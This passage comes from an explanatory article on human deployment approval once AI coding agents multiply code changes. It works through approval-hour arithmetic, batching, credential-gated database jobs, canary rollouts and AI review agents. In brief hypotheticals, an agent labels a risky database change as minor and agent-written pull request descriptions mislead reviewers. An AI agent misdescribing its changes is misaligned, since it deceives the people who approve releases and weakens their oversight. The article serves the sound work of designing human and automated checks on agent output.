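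If both increases applied to one team, each release would contain about 2.2 times as many commits as before (2.8 divided by 1.3). The approver would get slightly more requests, with much more to check in each.

### The hours that careful approval takes

The workload depends on both the number of deployments and what they contain. Suppose that, for each deployment, Owen needs five minutes to check the test results, the pipeline edits and the way to roll back, plus ten minutes to read each change. If the shop makes *D* deployments a week containing *C* changes in total, careful approval takes

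(5*D* + 10*C*) / 60 hours.

The minutes are assumed. The calculation also assumes that the approver hasn't already read the code, that one person approves each deployment, and that a change takes as long to read in a batch as on its own.

| Situation | Deployments a week | Changes in each | Approval time a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shop uses agents | 50 | 1 | 12.5 hours |
| Agents double the number of changes | 100 | 1 | 25 hours |
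| The shop batches the same changes | 10 | 10 | 17.5 hours |
| The approver spends 15 minutes on each batch | 10 | 10 | 2.5 hours |

Batching saves only 7.5 hours if Owen still reads everything. The last row leaves him one minute for each change after the five minutes of general checks, though it looks far more efficient. A manager who counted only approvals would see ten prompt decisions a week and no backlog.

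Larger batches also make a rejection more costly. If each change has an independent probability *p* of causing an incident, a release of *n* changes contains at least one bad change with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

At the 1.6% rate from the British review, a batch of ten has about a 15% chance of containing at least one bad change. If Owen finds one and rejects the release, he also holds up nine other changes that are probably fine, which gives him a reason to let a doubtful one through.

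Real teams have seen steeper increases. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* describes how the company more than doubled its daily pull requests with AI. If each pull request were a separate deployment that took 15 minutes to approve, daily approval time would rise from 7.5 to 17.5 hours. Anthropic reports that its own merges per day grew more than tenfold. Tenfold growth would raise the shop's weekly approval time from 12.5 to 125 hours, more than three people's full-time work.

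The shop can save the most time by not reading the code twice. If someone other than the requester carefully reviews each change before the merge, the deployment approver can spend five minutes on what that reviewer couldn't see, such as the other changes in the release and the state of the live system. A hundred deployments would take a little over eight hours. This works only if the merge review happened, and such reviews were becoming less common at the company He and colleagues studied.

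### Asking people about fewer changes

Many teams will have to reserve human approval for high-risk changes. The British regulator's suggestions include approving smaller operational changes automatically (Morgan Lewis, 2021). The shop could split its deploy job in two and keep a required reviewer only for the database job. If ten of its 100 weekly changes touched the database and Owen spent 30 minutes reviewing each one, he would need five hours a week.

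This arrangement ties the risk category to a credential. An agent could describe a database change as minor, but the job still couldn't get the password until Owen approved it. A label on the pull request would be much weaker, because an agent could choose the wrong one.

However, low-risk changes cause many failures because there are so many of them. In the British review, major changes accounted for about 2,600 of 13,767 incidents, or 19%. If people had reviewed only major changes, the changes behind the other 81% would have gone through without human review. The shop's checkout fix, for example, might alter one line and leave the database alone but affect every price. Routine maintenance can also be unsafe. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026), which covers 26,999 pull requests, describes agents doing chores such as updating lockfiles, and a lockfile edit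 can bring in a malicious library.

Small releases help limit this damage. The team can test one change more easily than ten, and when something breaks, it knows where to look. But requiring a person to approve every small release multiplies the requests, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated. Small releases therefore work best when most of them don't need a person's approval.

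There is still a good case for requiring human approval of high-risk changes. Even Anthropic, after publishing its results, recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when the stakes for production infrastructure are high.

### Letting software check the rest

An automated health check can run as a custom rule and, unlike Owen, applies the same threshold to the hundredth release of the week as to the first. But it runs before the new code reaches any customers, and it measures only what the team chose to measure. For example, it could miss a checkout that charges the wrong amount without producing errors.

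A gradual rollout tests the new version on real traffic. The shop would send it a small share of orders, watch the results and automatically restore the old version if they got worse. This can catch faults that neither a reviewer nor staging would reveal, but the first customers bear the cost, and a small shop may have to wait a long time for enough evidence. Suppose it takes 200 orders an hour, sends 10% of them to the new version, and has a fault that affects one order in 100. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the shop needs

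ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 299 orders,

which takes about 15 hours. A 30-minute trial would probably miss it. Automatic rollback also can't restore deleted rows or recover a leaked password, so database changes and new code that handles credentials still need a check beforehand.

A second AI reviewer can read every change before release. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested review agents on 1,000 pull requests from public repositories, each with a bug that people had later confirmed. The best agent identified 71.9% of the bugs in its five most serious comments. It also identified 64.2% of the bugs that the original reviewers had missed and people had found only after the merge. Five months earlier, an agent using an older model had identified 47.7% of all the bugs.

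These figures don't count false alarms. A team would soon ignore a reviewer that held up every release over a mistaken comment. The agents also did worse on large changes, and their performance fell by as much as 25.5% on one company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. Some relied on misleading pull request descriptions, which is a particular concern when another agent wrote the description.

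Putting a person after the AI reviewer would have added little in Anthropic's test. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers rejected only six of those, so using both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. Manji's engineers had a better use for a person, which was to try something the agent hadn't, such as real data or repeated runs. For the checkout fix, that could mean placing a staging order with an awkward price.

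### What a gate does when nobody refuses

A gate can be useful even if its approvers almost never reject anything. Ruth may fix a risky migration before she requests the deployment because she expects Owen to ask about it, and no rejection will appear in the record. None of the studies measures this effect. It will be weaker if Ruth lets an agent prepare and request the release without looking at it.

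Waiting for approval can also help. A timer provides the same delay with less effort, but a person can also hold a release because the payment provider is down or another team is in the middle of a repair. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports that the British regulator thought advisory boards might be playing this kind of "flight control" role. The role requires good knowledge of what else is happening and very little reading of code.

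Approval also assigns responsibility. According to DORA's guidance, regulations commonly require a second person's approval. A gate can meet that requirement without catching any bugs, but only if the named approver made the decision, which Manji couldn't establish for 71 merges.

Some bad deployments are also much easier to recognize than others. An approver doesn't need to read any code to reject a release that nobody on the team remembers starting, as in the Nx attack. Finding a rounding error among ten changes takes far more time and skill. Approval rates don't distinguish between these two cases.

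A team can test its own gate by planting faulty releases in a copy of the pipeline that can't reach any live system, and recording how many its approvers reject. Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If approvers caught none of ten faulty releases, their true catch rate could still be as high as 26%, using a 95% upper limit. If they caught none of 30, the limit would be just under 10%, and the team would have good reason to use the approval hours for better tests and faster rollback.
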